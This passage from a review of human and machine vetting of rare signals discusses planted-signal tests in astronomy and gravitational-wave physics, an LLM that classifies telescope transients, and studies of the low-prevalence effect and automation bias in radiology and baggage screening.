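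The software divides the recording into batches of 100 images. For each batch, it has a 25% chance of adding an artificial occultation to the brightness measurements of a randomly chosen star. Only about one in ten of these passes the detection threshold, because most are too shallow. After a typical observing run of an hour or two, the reviewer has 10 to 20 planted candidates to check, plus a handful of false positives, mainly from satellites and tracking errors.

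The team does not tell the reviewer which events are artificial, where the telescope was pointing, or whether the field was near the plane of the planets, where most of these bodies orbit. A reviewer who knew the field was near that plane might accept doubtful dips more readily than in a field where few are expected. The team also hides the Earth's speed across the field, which determines how long a real dip should last. Once the reviewer has accepted a candidate, the team can therefore use its duration as an independent check.

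Over 100 nights in 2021, human reviewers wrongly rejected fewer than 2% of the planted occultations that reached them, even among the weak ones. They marked about another 12% of the weak ones as only "possible", so if the team counted only confident verdicts, recall on weak events would be about 86%. The software missed far more. It found more than half of the occultations by bodies with a radius of about 2.6 kilometres, but fewer than one in ten of those by bodies a quarter of that size. A more sensitive search might therefore improve the survey more than better human review would.

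Two features of the design probably help the reviewer. First, almost everything that looks like an occultation is planted. Real ones occur about once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours of watching a single star, and one run that Nir and colleagues describe collected about 2,100 such hours. At that rate, a reviewer would see at least 50 planted occultations, and perhaps more than 900, for every real one, so accepting a good-looking dip is a routine decision, unlike announcing a discovery. Second, the procedure changes the star's measured brightness, but the reviewer also sees small pictures of the star taken at the same moment. Unless the team dims those as well, a careful reviewer might notice a deep dip in the measurements with no matching change in the pictures.

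The same simulation code produces both the planted dips and the patterns that the software looks for, so the test cannot measure how well dips of an unexpected shape are detected. For example, some stars in the survey brightened sharply for a few images. A few of these events could have been genuine occultations, since a passing body can briefly focus a star's light towards the observer. The team does not classify them as occultations because sunlight glinting off a satellite looks the same. Tests with planted dips cannot measure how many real events this policy discards.

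### Planted planets and scrambled ones

NASA's Kepler space telescope looked for planets by their transits, the regular passages in front of a star that dim its light. For the earlier catalogues, a team of people examined plots of each candidate and voted on it. The mission then turned the team's reasoning into fixed rules in a program called the Robovetter, and used it alone to build the final catalogue.

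Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, tested the Robovetter with false candidates as well as real ones. To measure recall, they added artificial transits to the telescope's data. To make false candidates, they inverted some stars' brightness records, so that real dips became rises and only noise could imitate a transit. They also shuffled blocks of data so that real transits no longer came at regular intervals. Any planet the software found in the inverted or shuffled data had to be a false alarm.

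This gives an estimate of purity that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a candidate. Let r be the share of these false alarms that the Robovetter rejects. Suppose that it rejects R candidates in the real data and accepts A, and that nearly all of the rejected ones were noise. There must have been about R/r false alarms altogether, so R(1 − r)/r of them got through, and

purity = 1 − R(1 − r)/(rA).

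For example, if r = 0.99, R = 10,000 and A = 200, the software rejects 99% of the noise, but about 101 false alarms still get through and purity is only about 50%.

The results were good for planets with orbits shorter than 100 days, with recall above 85% and purity above 98%. For weak candidates with orbits of 200 to 500 days around stars broadly like the Sun, recall was 76.7% and purity 50.5%, so about half of the accepted candidates were probably noise. This second group matters most to anyone looking for planets like the Earth. Purity here counts only noise as false, so an accepted candidate could still be a pair of stars eclipsing each other.

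These scores measure only the Robovetter, so they do not show whether the human team would have done better or worse on the same candidates. That comparison matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to replace people with rules. Thompson and colleagues credit automation with making the tests possible. A program can judge tens of thousands of artificial candidates overnight, and again whenever a rule changes, which is too much work for a team of volunteers with other jobs. The team's standards may also drift between catalogues. A fair comparison, however, would need only a few hundred planted and scrambled candidates, mixed into the team's normal work.

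### A false discovery for a whole collaboration

Physicists have also used a planted signal to test a whole organisation. On 16 September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, which ran gravitational-wave detectors in the United States and Italy, secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate the merger of two dense stellar remnants. Nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave. The several hundred other scientists in the collaborations knew that such a test might happen but not when.

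Software flagged the signal within minutes, and the collaborations asked several telescopes to look for a matching flash of light. The signal appeared to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so people named it the Big Dog. Over the next six months, the collaborations checked the instruments, estimated that noise would imitate such a signal less than once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. On 14 March 2011, the leaders opened a sealed envelope in front of the members and revealed that the signal was artificial.

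The truth in this case was completely independent of the reviewers, and the test covered steps that ordinary planted events never reach, such as arguing over statistics and agreeing on the wording of a claim. But one success in one attempt is almost useless for measuring recall, because it is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 5% to 100%. An earlier secret test, in September 2007, had a less clear result. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent years with the collaboration, recounts in *Gravity's Ghost* (2011) that its members also found that signal but decided the evidence was too weak to claim a detection.

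Neither exercise tested whether the collaboration would have rejected noise that looked like a convincing signal. The practice also led many members to assume that the detectors' first real gravitational wave, recorded in September 2015, was another drill, and the leaders had to establish that nobody had planted it.

### When the answer key is a human label

Planting signals takes effort, and many studies instead grade a classifier or reviewer against labels assigned by people, so the score measures agreement with those people. Suppose experts label 1,000 real objects and 1,000 artefacts and, like the Sloan scanners, mistake 44 of the real objects for artefacts. A perfect classifier would lose marks for accepting those 44, while one that had learned to copy the experts' mistakes would get a perfect score.

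Du Buisson and colleagues examined Sloan objects whose labels all six of their classifiers had contradicted. Some objects labelled real showed a bright patch beside a dark one, the usual sign of slightly misaligned images. One labelled an artefact had the round shape of a real source. The researchers concluded that some of the original labels might be wrong, and that such errors pass from the training data into the test. Rubin's first classifier similarly learned from volunteers' labels to undervalue faint sources, and the bias became apparent only when staff inserted artificial stars.

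Volunteers' labels can also be extended to candidates that no volunteer has judged. *Participatory Science and Machine Learning Applied to Millions of Sources* (House, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of distant galaxies in which at least ten volunteers judged each of about 190,000 candidates. The team averaged the votes, used software to place candidates with similar spectra close together, and extended the scores to the rest of a sample of 1.2 million, so each judged candidate represents about six on average. Averaging ten votes removes much of the error from individual carelessness, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most volunteers share, and such a mistake could spread to every similar spectrum in the sample.

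Experts have the same trouble with difficult cases, and gravitational-wave specialists disagree about some of theirs. A study that relies on labels can still be useful, especially for comparing two methods on the same data, but its absolute numbers are less reliable than those from a planted-signal test.

### Volunteers' votes and machine scores

The best-known test of people and software working together has this limitation. Supernova Hunters, a website that Wright and colleagues launched in July 2016, showed volunteers candidates from Pan-STARRS1, a survey telescope in Hawaii. A neural network first scored every candidate from 0 to 1, and the team discarded those at or below 0.436, which left about 5,800 new detections a week. For each one, at least seven volunteers compared the new image, an older one and the difference between them, and voted on whether the detection was real.

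The human score was the share of volunteers who had voted "real". The combined score was the average of the human score and the network's score. If the network gave a candidate 0.6 and six out of seven volunteers accepted it, its combined score was 0.73. The team compared all three scores with experts' labels for 10,908 objects. The table shows the percentage of real objects that each method missed when its cutoff let through a given share of false ones. In the last column, the software gave more weight to volunteers with a good record.

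| False objects accepted | Volunteers | Network | Average of both | Weighted volunteers and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.9 | 90.1 | 58.7 | 54.5 |
| 5% | 56.3 | 69.7 | 35.8 | 30.2 |
| 10% | 45.6 | 46.7 | 23.8 | 20.5 |

The combination performed best because the volunteers and the network made different mistakes. Volunteers were good at judging bright objects but struggled with those near the limit of detection. The network did well at around 20th magnitude, which is faint, but often misjudged objects brighter than 17th because its training data included few of them. Candidates that nearly all the volunteers accepted were almost always real, though many real ones got few votes. Even the candidates the network scored highest included many artefacts. The correlation between the two scores was just 0.12.

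Averaging two scores helps more when their errors are less correlated. If the errors have equal variance and correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. The variance falls to 60% of its original value when ρ is 0.2, but only to 95% when ρ is 0.9. For two classifiers trained on the same images and labels, the correlation might well be closer to 0.9.

The weighting in the last column initially treats every volunteer as a random guesser, then updates its estimate of each volunteer's accuracy using their votes on objects that experts have already labelled. It assumes that only 1% of detections are real. If a volunteer is right 90% of the time about both real and false objects, a vote of "real" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. One such vote raises the probability from 1% to about 8%, two raise it to 45% and three to 88%. The calculation treats the votes as independent,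 so the probability will be too high when everyone mistakes an artefact for a real object for the same reason.

For a week, the team lowered the network's cutoff to 0.3 to see what the software had been discarding. The supernova SN 2016fev scored 0.39, so the normal cutoff would have removed it before anyone looked. Every volunteer who saw it voted "real", which gave it a combined score of about 0.7. Identifying it depended on the lower cutoff as much as on the volunteers.

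It is harder to know how far to trust the percentages in the table. Team members, normally one of two people, supplied the expert labels while reviewing the machine learning results, and some of the "missed" objects may not have been real. The team did have an outside check on asteroids, which look just like supernovae in a single image but appear at predictable positions in an official database. Wright and colleagues suggest planting real and false detections in future so that results no longer depend on every expert label being correct. They warn that the planted detections must resemble what the telescope actually detects.

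The miss rates are also high because the cutoff had already removed the obvious artefacts. On its original test set, the network would have missed about 21% of real objects while accepting 1% of false ones. In the volunteers' queue, it missed 90.1% at the same false-positive rate. The data were different, but the cutoff probably explains a large part of the gap. Anyone planning a review around a classifier's published accuracy should expect a similar drop on the candidates that people see.

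### A language model that grades its own explanations

In a newer approach, a general-purpose language model sorts the candidates and explains its decisions. Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025), in *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, gave Google's Gemini written instructions and only 15 examples from each of three surveys, each with an astronomer's description. Gemini then classified 2,000 to 3,200 candidates per survey as real or bogus and described what it found in the images. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that Google has since replaced.

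| Survey | Recall | Purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-STARRS | 93.1% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| MeerLICHT | 98.7% | 87.7% | 93.4% |
| ATLAS | 94.5% | 88.5% | 91.9% |

The average accuracy of 93% is impressive for 15 examples, when conventional classifiers may need many thousands, but it would not be enough for a live survey. The figures for MeerLICHT, a small telescope in South Africa, imply that Gemini accepted about 11% of artefacts. In the test, artefacts only slightly outnumbered real objects. With ten artefacts to each real source, Rubin's estimate for its raw detections, only about 48% of the detections Gemini accepted would be real. Each answer also takes several seconds, and processing a night of ten million alerts could cost thousands of dollars. Stoppa and colleagues suggest screening everything with a fast classifier and saving the language model for interesting or ambiguous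 cases.

A model used in that way should also indicate which of its answers a person needs to check. Stoppa and colleagues had Gemini reread its explanations and rate the coherence of each from 0 to 5. The ratings tended to be lower when the classification was wrong. They then reviewed low-rated MeerLICHT cases, added a few of the hard ones to the examples and reran the test, and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.7%.

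This makes self-rating a plausible deferral signal, but the study did not test it as a deferral rule. A survey would need to know what share of the mistakes fall below a given rating, and how many correct answers do too. Mistakes that Gemini rates as perfectly coherent would never reach a person, and language models tested on other tasks have often been confident and wrong. Six months later, after Google had updated the model under the same name, the team repeated the original test with new sets of 15 ordinary examples, and accuracy was 96.2%. An update that nobody at the observatory had asked for raised accuracy nearly as much as the careful choice of hard cases had. The next update could just as easily change the ratings and make a survey's cutoff unreliable.

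Twelve astronomers rated the explanations for 200 MeerLICHT candidates on the same scale. The average was above 4, and all the raters agreed on about 120 candidates. Correct classifications generally got higher ratings than wrong ones, though at an accuracy of 93.4% a sample of 200 would contain only about 13 wrong ones. The astronomers could see Gemini's classification while judging whether the text matched the images. The ratings don't show whether such explanations help a reviewer catch errors or just make the classification more persuasive.

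None of these tests used independently verified labels. Experts had labelled all of the MeerLICHT candidates by eye. For the other two surveys, experts had labelled the real half, and the bogus half came from lists of detections that the surveys' own software had rejected. If one of those lists contained a faint supernova and Gemini correctly classified it as real, the test would count that as an error.

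### Hubble's anomalies, checked by one of their finders

Public accounts of the anomaly search of the Hubble Space Telescope's archive make human confirmation sound stronger than it was. According to ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026), two astronomers used software named AnomalyMatch to search nearly 100 million small images in two and a half days and found nearly 1,400 anomalous objects. It also says that they inspected the top-rated sources themselves and that more than 1,300 were true anomalies, which would be a purity of well over 90%.

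The astronomers' own paper, *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts* (O'Ryan and Gómez, 2025), gives a lower figure than the announcement. They took the 5,000 highest-scoring images and removed duplicates, which left 1,339. O'Ryan alone sorted these into classes. He judged 163 to be ordinary, which left 1,176 anomalies and a purity of about 88%. The 1,176 include 43 that he could not classify. The announcement's figure of more than 1,300 is close to the number of candidates before he rejected any.

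O'Ryan had little evidence beyond each object's shape and any papers already published on it. The 86 new gravitational lenses from the search are still candidates and need new observations or detailed modelling to confirm them. O'Ryan and Gómez point out that spiral arms can look much like the arcs of a lens. The classifier and the reviewer were also not independent. The software learned over several rounds in which a user labelled its highest-scoring images, so by the end it was searching for the sort of thing its makers found interesting. We would therefore expect the classifier and the reviewer to agree often.

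Such a search can also drift far from its original target. O'Ryan and Gómez set out to find edge-on discs of gas and dust around young stars, starting with three examples. The search widened as they labelled other odd-looking objects, and nearly half of the objects on the final list were merging galaxies. The list included two of the discs they were looking for, both already known.

Nobody knows how many anomalies the search missed. The reviewer could see only the 5,000 top-ranked images, 0.005% of the archive, and the search included no sample of lower-ranked images and no planted objects. Astronomers can simulate gravitational lenses quite realistically. Adding a few hundred simulated lenses to the archive's images before the next run would show how many reach the top 5,000, and including those in the reviewer's list would show how many the reviewer accepts.

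## Laboratory and clinical experiments on people who check machines

Planted signals show how many real events reviewers reject, but seldom why. Psychologists and doctors have looked for the reasons by changing the conditions of a search, such as how rare the target is or what machine output the reviewer sees, and counting the mistakes. Most of their subjects examined letters on a screen, X-rays of luggage or mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), so applying the results to astronomical candidates takes some care.

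### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search artificial baggage images for targets. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

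People might miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they want more evidence before they say yes. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. If H is the share of targets that a person reports and F is the share of non-targets reported by mistake, then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who accepts 90% of real events and 10% of artefacts has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of zero. If the same reviewer becomes more cautious without losing any ability, and recall drops to 70%, the share of artefacts accepted drops to about 2%.

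In laboratory experiments, people miss rare targets mostly because they become more reluctant to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and the team could use fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. They found no reliable difference between novices and professional screeners or radiologists.

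The most realistic experiment is itself a planted-signal test. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work.

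The six knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them, so rarity was not the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic. The false alarms also suggest that something besides caution changed. Radiologists flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, so sensitivity fell from about 1.8 to 1.4. If they had only become more cautious, a miss rate of 30% should have come with about 10% false alarms. The difference between 10% and 20% could be chance, since there were only 50 healthy cases, but hurry or interruptions could also explain it. An observatory can offset caution by asking reviewers to accept more doubtful candidates, but that would not make them more attentive.

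Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied attention directly in 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. People missed the rare targets mainly when their minds had wandered. A related problem is vigilance decline, the tendency to detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in the classic vigilance experiments were brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Most candidates in an astronomer's queue also stay on the screen, so a moment's inattention does less harm there than at a radar screen.

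Even trained screeners detect threats less well when threats are rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested airport staff on five sets of X-rayed bags, of which only the fourth contained many guns, knives or bombs. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over when threats became rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

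When targets are very common, people make the opposite mistake and raise more false alarms. An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) describes this effect in a simulated baggage search where 98% of bags contained a target. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* reports that both trainees and novices declared more false matches when 90% of the fingerprint pairs matched.

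Reviewers see mostly good candidates when software has already removed most of the false ones, or when their own team has planted most of the good ones. This is the case in the search for small bodies beyond Neptune, so we expect its reviewer to accept too many false dips in starlight. The team can't measure that error with planted dips, which only show how often the reviewer rejects good ones.

### Planted targets as a remedy

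Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers working together. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with bursts in which targets were common and telling people after each answer whether they were right.

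*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target. Ten blocks of 40 bags were mixed in, and half the bags in these blocks contained a target. People missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms. Later studies with airport screeners and with cytologists, who look for cancer in cell samples, found that such bursts of frequent targets improved sensitivity too. The benefit wears off within a few dozen images.

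Planting single targets throughout the search works as well as planting them in a burst. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the team mixed in 50 extra displays with known targets and told the students afterwards where each one was, the students found more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

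In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Becker and colleagues then tracked people's eyes while planting one letter four times as often as the other. Detection rose from 68% to 76%, but people looked at about as many letters as before. They looked first at those that resembled the more common planted target. A survey that plants only ordinary supernovae may therefore make its reviewers better at recognizing ordinary supernovae but no better at recognizing a new kind of object.

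Planting targets also takes effort that a team could spend in other ways. Chen and Howe compared it with double reading, in which two people check every image. Each person in the planted-target group checked half as many ordinary images, and the planted ones raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. This group found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in the ability to tell images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. The two groups were meant to have equal workloads, but in the first experiment people with planted targets took 23 seconds to declare an image empty, against 13.5 seconds in the other group. Only 14 people did the initial searching, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

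Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners when they have caught one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports on a sample of 600 such images from a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. The researchers looked for artefacts and implausible arrangements, such as a weapon that could not have fitted where it appeared. If screeners can recognize a planted image by its flaws, their score overstates how often they catch real weapons, and astronomers face the same risk with artificial supernovae.

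Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "absent" when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some tasks where people classify one item at a time without feedback, the shift reverses, and people widen their idea of the rare category as it becomes rarer.

Astronomers usually learn whether they were right weeks later or never, so laboratory studies with instant feedback probably overstate how cautious astronomers become. But the radiologists in the hospital study also received no feedback on the cancers they missed, and they still missed 30%. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from summaries given after a block of images, though all six comparisons came from one publication.

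### Wrong advice from a machine

Checking an accurate machine also means searching for rare errors. Seeing the machine's answer first makes the reviewer's task harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that answer when other evidence should have led the reviewer to reject it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from new AI software. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

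*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller test in which nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without software that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The table shows how often readers in the mammogram study gave the right category, and how often readers in the aneurysm study rated a scan unremarkable when the software's mark was false.

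| Experience | Mammograms, right advice | Mammograms, wrong advice | Brain scans, no software | Brain scans, false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped readers in both studies, but it protected them fully only in the second, where each figure is based on just 30 readings. The mammogram columns compare right advice with wrong advice, so the gap includes both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. The brain-scan columns compare wrong advice with no advice, so the gap reflects only the harm.

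That harm can determine whether a review is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a candidate had a 10% chance of being real. If the reviewer rejects false candidates as often as the inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable, reviewing without the software's mark gains 1.7 points on average, and reviewing with it loses 5.5. This calculation counts any rating above "unremarkable" as acceptance, which is too strict, but the change from gain to loss shows how much the value of a review depends on what the reviewer sees first.

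Teaching people about AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, the physicians diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions for all six cases, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the errors lowered the second group's average score on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

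*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed an AI system's wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved results overall but led people into errors on hard cases. An observatory that measured only average accuracy would consider such an assistant a success, even though hard cases are where the observatory most needs a human check.

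### Readers who distrust the software

People don't always defer to machines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists were the second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was either another radiologist or commercial software, chosen at random for each case. The second readers could see the first reader's marks and had the final say. They judged each breast separately, which gave 1,760 pairs of readings.

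| First reader's verdict | Second reader agreed | Second reader overturned it |
|---|---|---|
| Found a cancer | 303 | 13 |
| Missed a cancer | 32 | 20 |
| Flagged a healthy breast | 201 | 193 |
| Cleared a healthy breast | 943 | 55 |

The odds that the second reader would correct a first reader's mistake were about twice as high when the first reader was the software rather than a person. In half the cases, the team told the second readers whether a person or the software had gone first, which raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

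The readers' preparation may explain why they were so much more sceptical than those in the 2023 study. Before they started, they had read a one-page summary of the software's performance and common failures, whereas the 2023 readers had seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The two studies differ in many other ways, and one of Sossavi's co-authors works for the software's maker. Even so, telling reviewers how a classifier usually fails is easy enough to try.

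Even these sceptical readers rejected only 49% of false flags, while accepting 96% of correct ones, counting flags from human and software first readers together. In the earlier model, a reviewer like this is not worth consulting about a candidate with a 10% chance of being real. The readers corrected 63% of the software's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on harmless lumps, which look more like tumours.

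Final accuracy was lower when the software read first (80.8%) than when it did not (85.0%). The software flagged more healthy breasts than the radiologists did, and the extra scrutiny did not make up for these false alarms.

### When two are worse than one

The same table shows when a check does more harm than good. Let a be the share of cases that the first reader gets right, g the share of wrong verdicts that the second reader corrects, and h the share of right verdicts that the second reader spoils. The second reader improves accuracy only if

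(1 − a)g > ah.

Here g is 213 out of 446, or 48%, and h is 68 out of 1,314, or 5%. Second readers like these would raise accuracy if the first reader were right less than about 90% of the time, and lower it if the first reader were right more often than that. If the first reader were right 99% of the time, accuracy would drop to about 94%. This assumes that the second readers' habits don't change as the first reader improves, and it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

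In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and software together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the average shortfall as 0.23 standard deviations, which is small. According to Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*, the combination usually beat the person working alone. A laboratory that compares its staff with and without software may therefore see an improvement without noticing that the software alone would have done better.

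Results depended heavily on whether people or the software were more accurate to begin with. MIT Sloan reports that combining the two worked best where people outperformed the software. Where people were weaker, giving them the final decision lowered accuracy. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where software alone was right 73% of the time and people did worse. The experiments all predate mid-2023, and software has improved a great deal since. If the pattern still applies, human checks now lower accuracy on some tasks where they used to raise it.

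This is less discouraging for astronomy, for two reasons. Reviewers there usually see only the candidates that software has flagged, and when the events are rare, most of those flags are wrong, so a reviewer has many errors to correct. A team can also combine two opinions so that neither alone decides the result, as Supernova Hunters did by averaging the volunteers' votes with the network's score.

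### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The largest trial of this kind used software to decide how much human attention each case needed. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results of the MASAI trial, which compared that practice with using software to assign each case to one or two radiologists and help them find suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to the two systems between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

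The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rate as 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 women. The trial showed that screening with the software was not worse by more than a margin set in advance, but a difference of 11 women is too small to show that it was better on this measure.

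The other results favour the software. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. In earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), screening with the software took 44% less reading work and detected 29% more cancers. If we ignore the time spent settling disagreements, a 44% saving means about 88% of the mammograms had only one reader.

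The trial is strong evidence for directing human review to the cases that software rates as high-risk, because it took place in ordinary practice and included cancers that everyone missed at first. But it changed both the number of readers and the marks they saw, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also had no group in which the software decided alone.

Astronomers would find such a trial hard to copy. A national health system can count missed tumours because they grow until someone finds them, but a supernova fades, so astronomers learn that a reviewer missed one only if another survey caught it.

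### Verdict first or score first

None of these experiments randomly varied whether reviewers committed to an answer before seeing the machine's. The brain-scan study comes closest, because the same readers judged each case with and without the software. On scans with a false mark, the inexperienced readers did much better without the software.

If the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the score, the team has a separate opinion to average with the score. If the reviewer may change the verdict after seeing the score, the team can also count how many changes were right and how many were wrong, which gives g and h directly.

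Hiding the software's answer has a drawback in radiology, because its marks show the reader where to look. This is hardly a problem in most astronomical queues, where the candidate is already at the centre of the image and the score adds no information about where to look.

The value of a second reader depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Suppose two independent readers each perform as the hospital radiologists did in the clinic, finding 70% of cancers and flagging 20% of healthy cases. If one "yes" is enough, a rule that suits decisions to keep data, the pair finds 91% of the cancers and flags 36% of the healthy cases. If both must say "yes", a rule that suits public announcements, the figures fall to 49% and 4%.

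Real pairs fall short of this because their mistakes overlap. In Sossavi's study, the second reader missed 4% of the cancers that the first reader had found and 62% of those that the first had missed. Some of those cancers were hard to spot, but the second readers could also see that the first had left the area unmarked. Becker and colleagues note that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether using two readers reduces the low-prevalence effect. Two people who have learned that targets are rare are likely to be cautious about the same candidates.

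There is less evidence on explanations. Clark cites the results pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues to question the value of showing people a machine's reasoning and confidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that a language model's fluent, assured text could worsen automation bias, but reports finding no study that tested this directly, so the question also remains open for Gemini's explanations of telescope images.

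### From radiologists to astronomers

An astronomer often has advantages a radiologist lacks. The object may have months of earlier measurements, a colleague can look at it the next day, and a spectrum can show what it is before anyone makes a claim. Few of these help with the first look, when a scanner has half a minute and thousands of candidates. They also help only with the candidates the scanner accepts, because nobody orders a spectrum of one dismissed as an artefact.

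The tasks differ too. People searching a mammogram or a suitcase often miss a target because they never look directly at it. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted targets reduced these misses but did not reliably change how often people looked at a target and failed to recognize it. An astronomer looking at a small image centered on the candidate can make only the second kind of mistake, so planted supernovae may improve recall less than the letter experiments suggest, though they are still a good way to measure it.

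The greatest uncertainty is how rarity affects detection. Most laboratory studies used targets that appeared in 2–5% of images, and few went below 1%. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches in a phone game about airport security and found that players detected the rarest items very poorly. The relationship with frequency was logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

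In the 2005 baggage experiment, that increase in misses was about 14 points. If the trend continued, a reviewer would miss about 44% of targets that made up 0.1% of the queue, as in the earlier example of ten real events in a million. Game players and volunteers do not represent trained astronomers well. The Sloan scanners accepted about 96% of planted supernovae, but those were ordinary supernovae in a survey designed to find them. Neither figure reliably predicts how often a reviewer would miss a kind of event they might see once in a career.

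## Nuclear-test and asteroid monitoring: people check before release

Analysts who watch for nuclear explosions rarely see a real one. They confirm some 30,000 earthquakes and other events a year, and the only known nuclear explosions since 1998 are North Korea's six, between 2006 and 2017. Dangerous asteroid impacts are rarer still. In both fields, software produces candidates within hours and people check them before the authoritative result goes out, whereas at gravitational-wave observatories people check afterwards.

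### Automatic lists and the reviewed bulletin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it (CTBTO) already runs the sensors that would verify compliance. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, out of a planned 321. Most record seismic waves, sound in the ocean or infrasound (sound too low for people to hear). The rest collect radioactive particles and gases.

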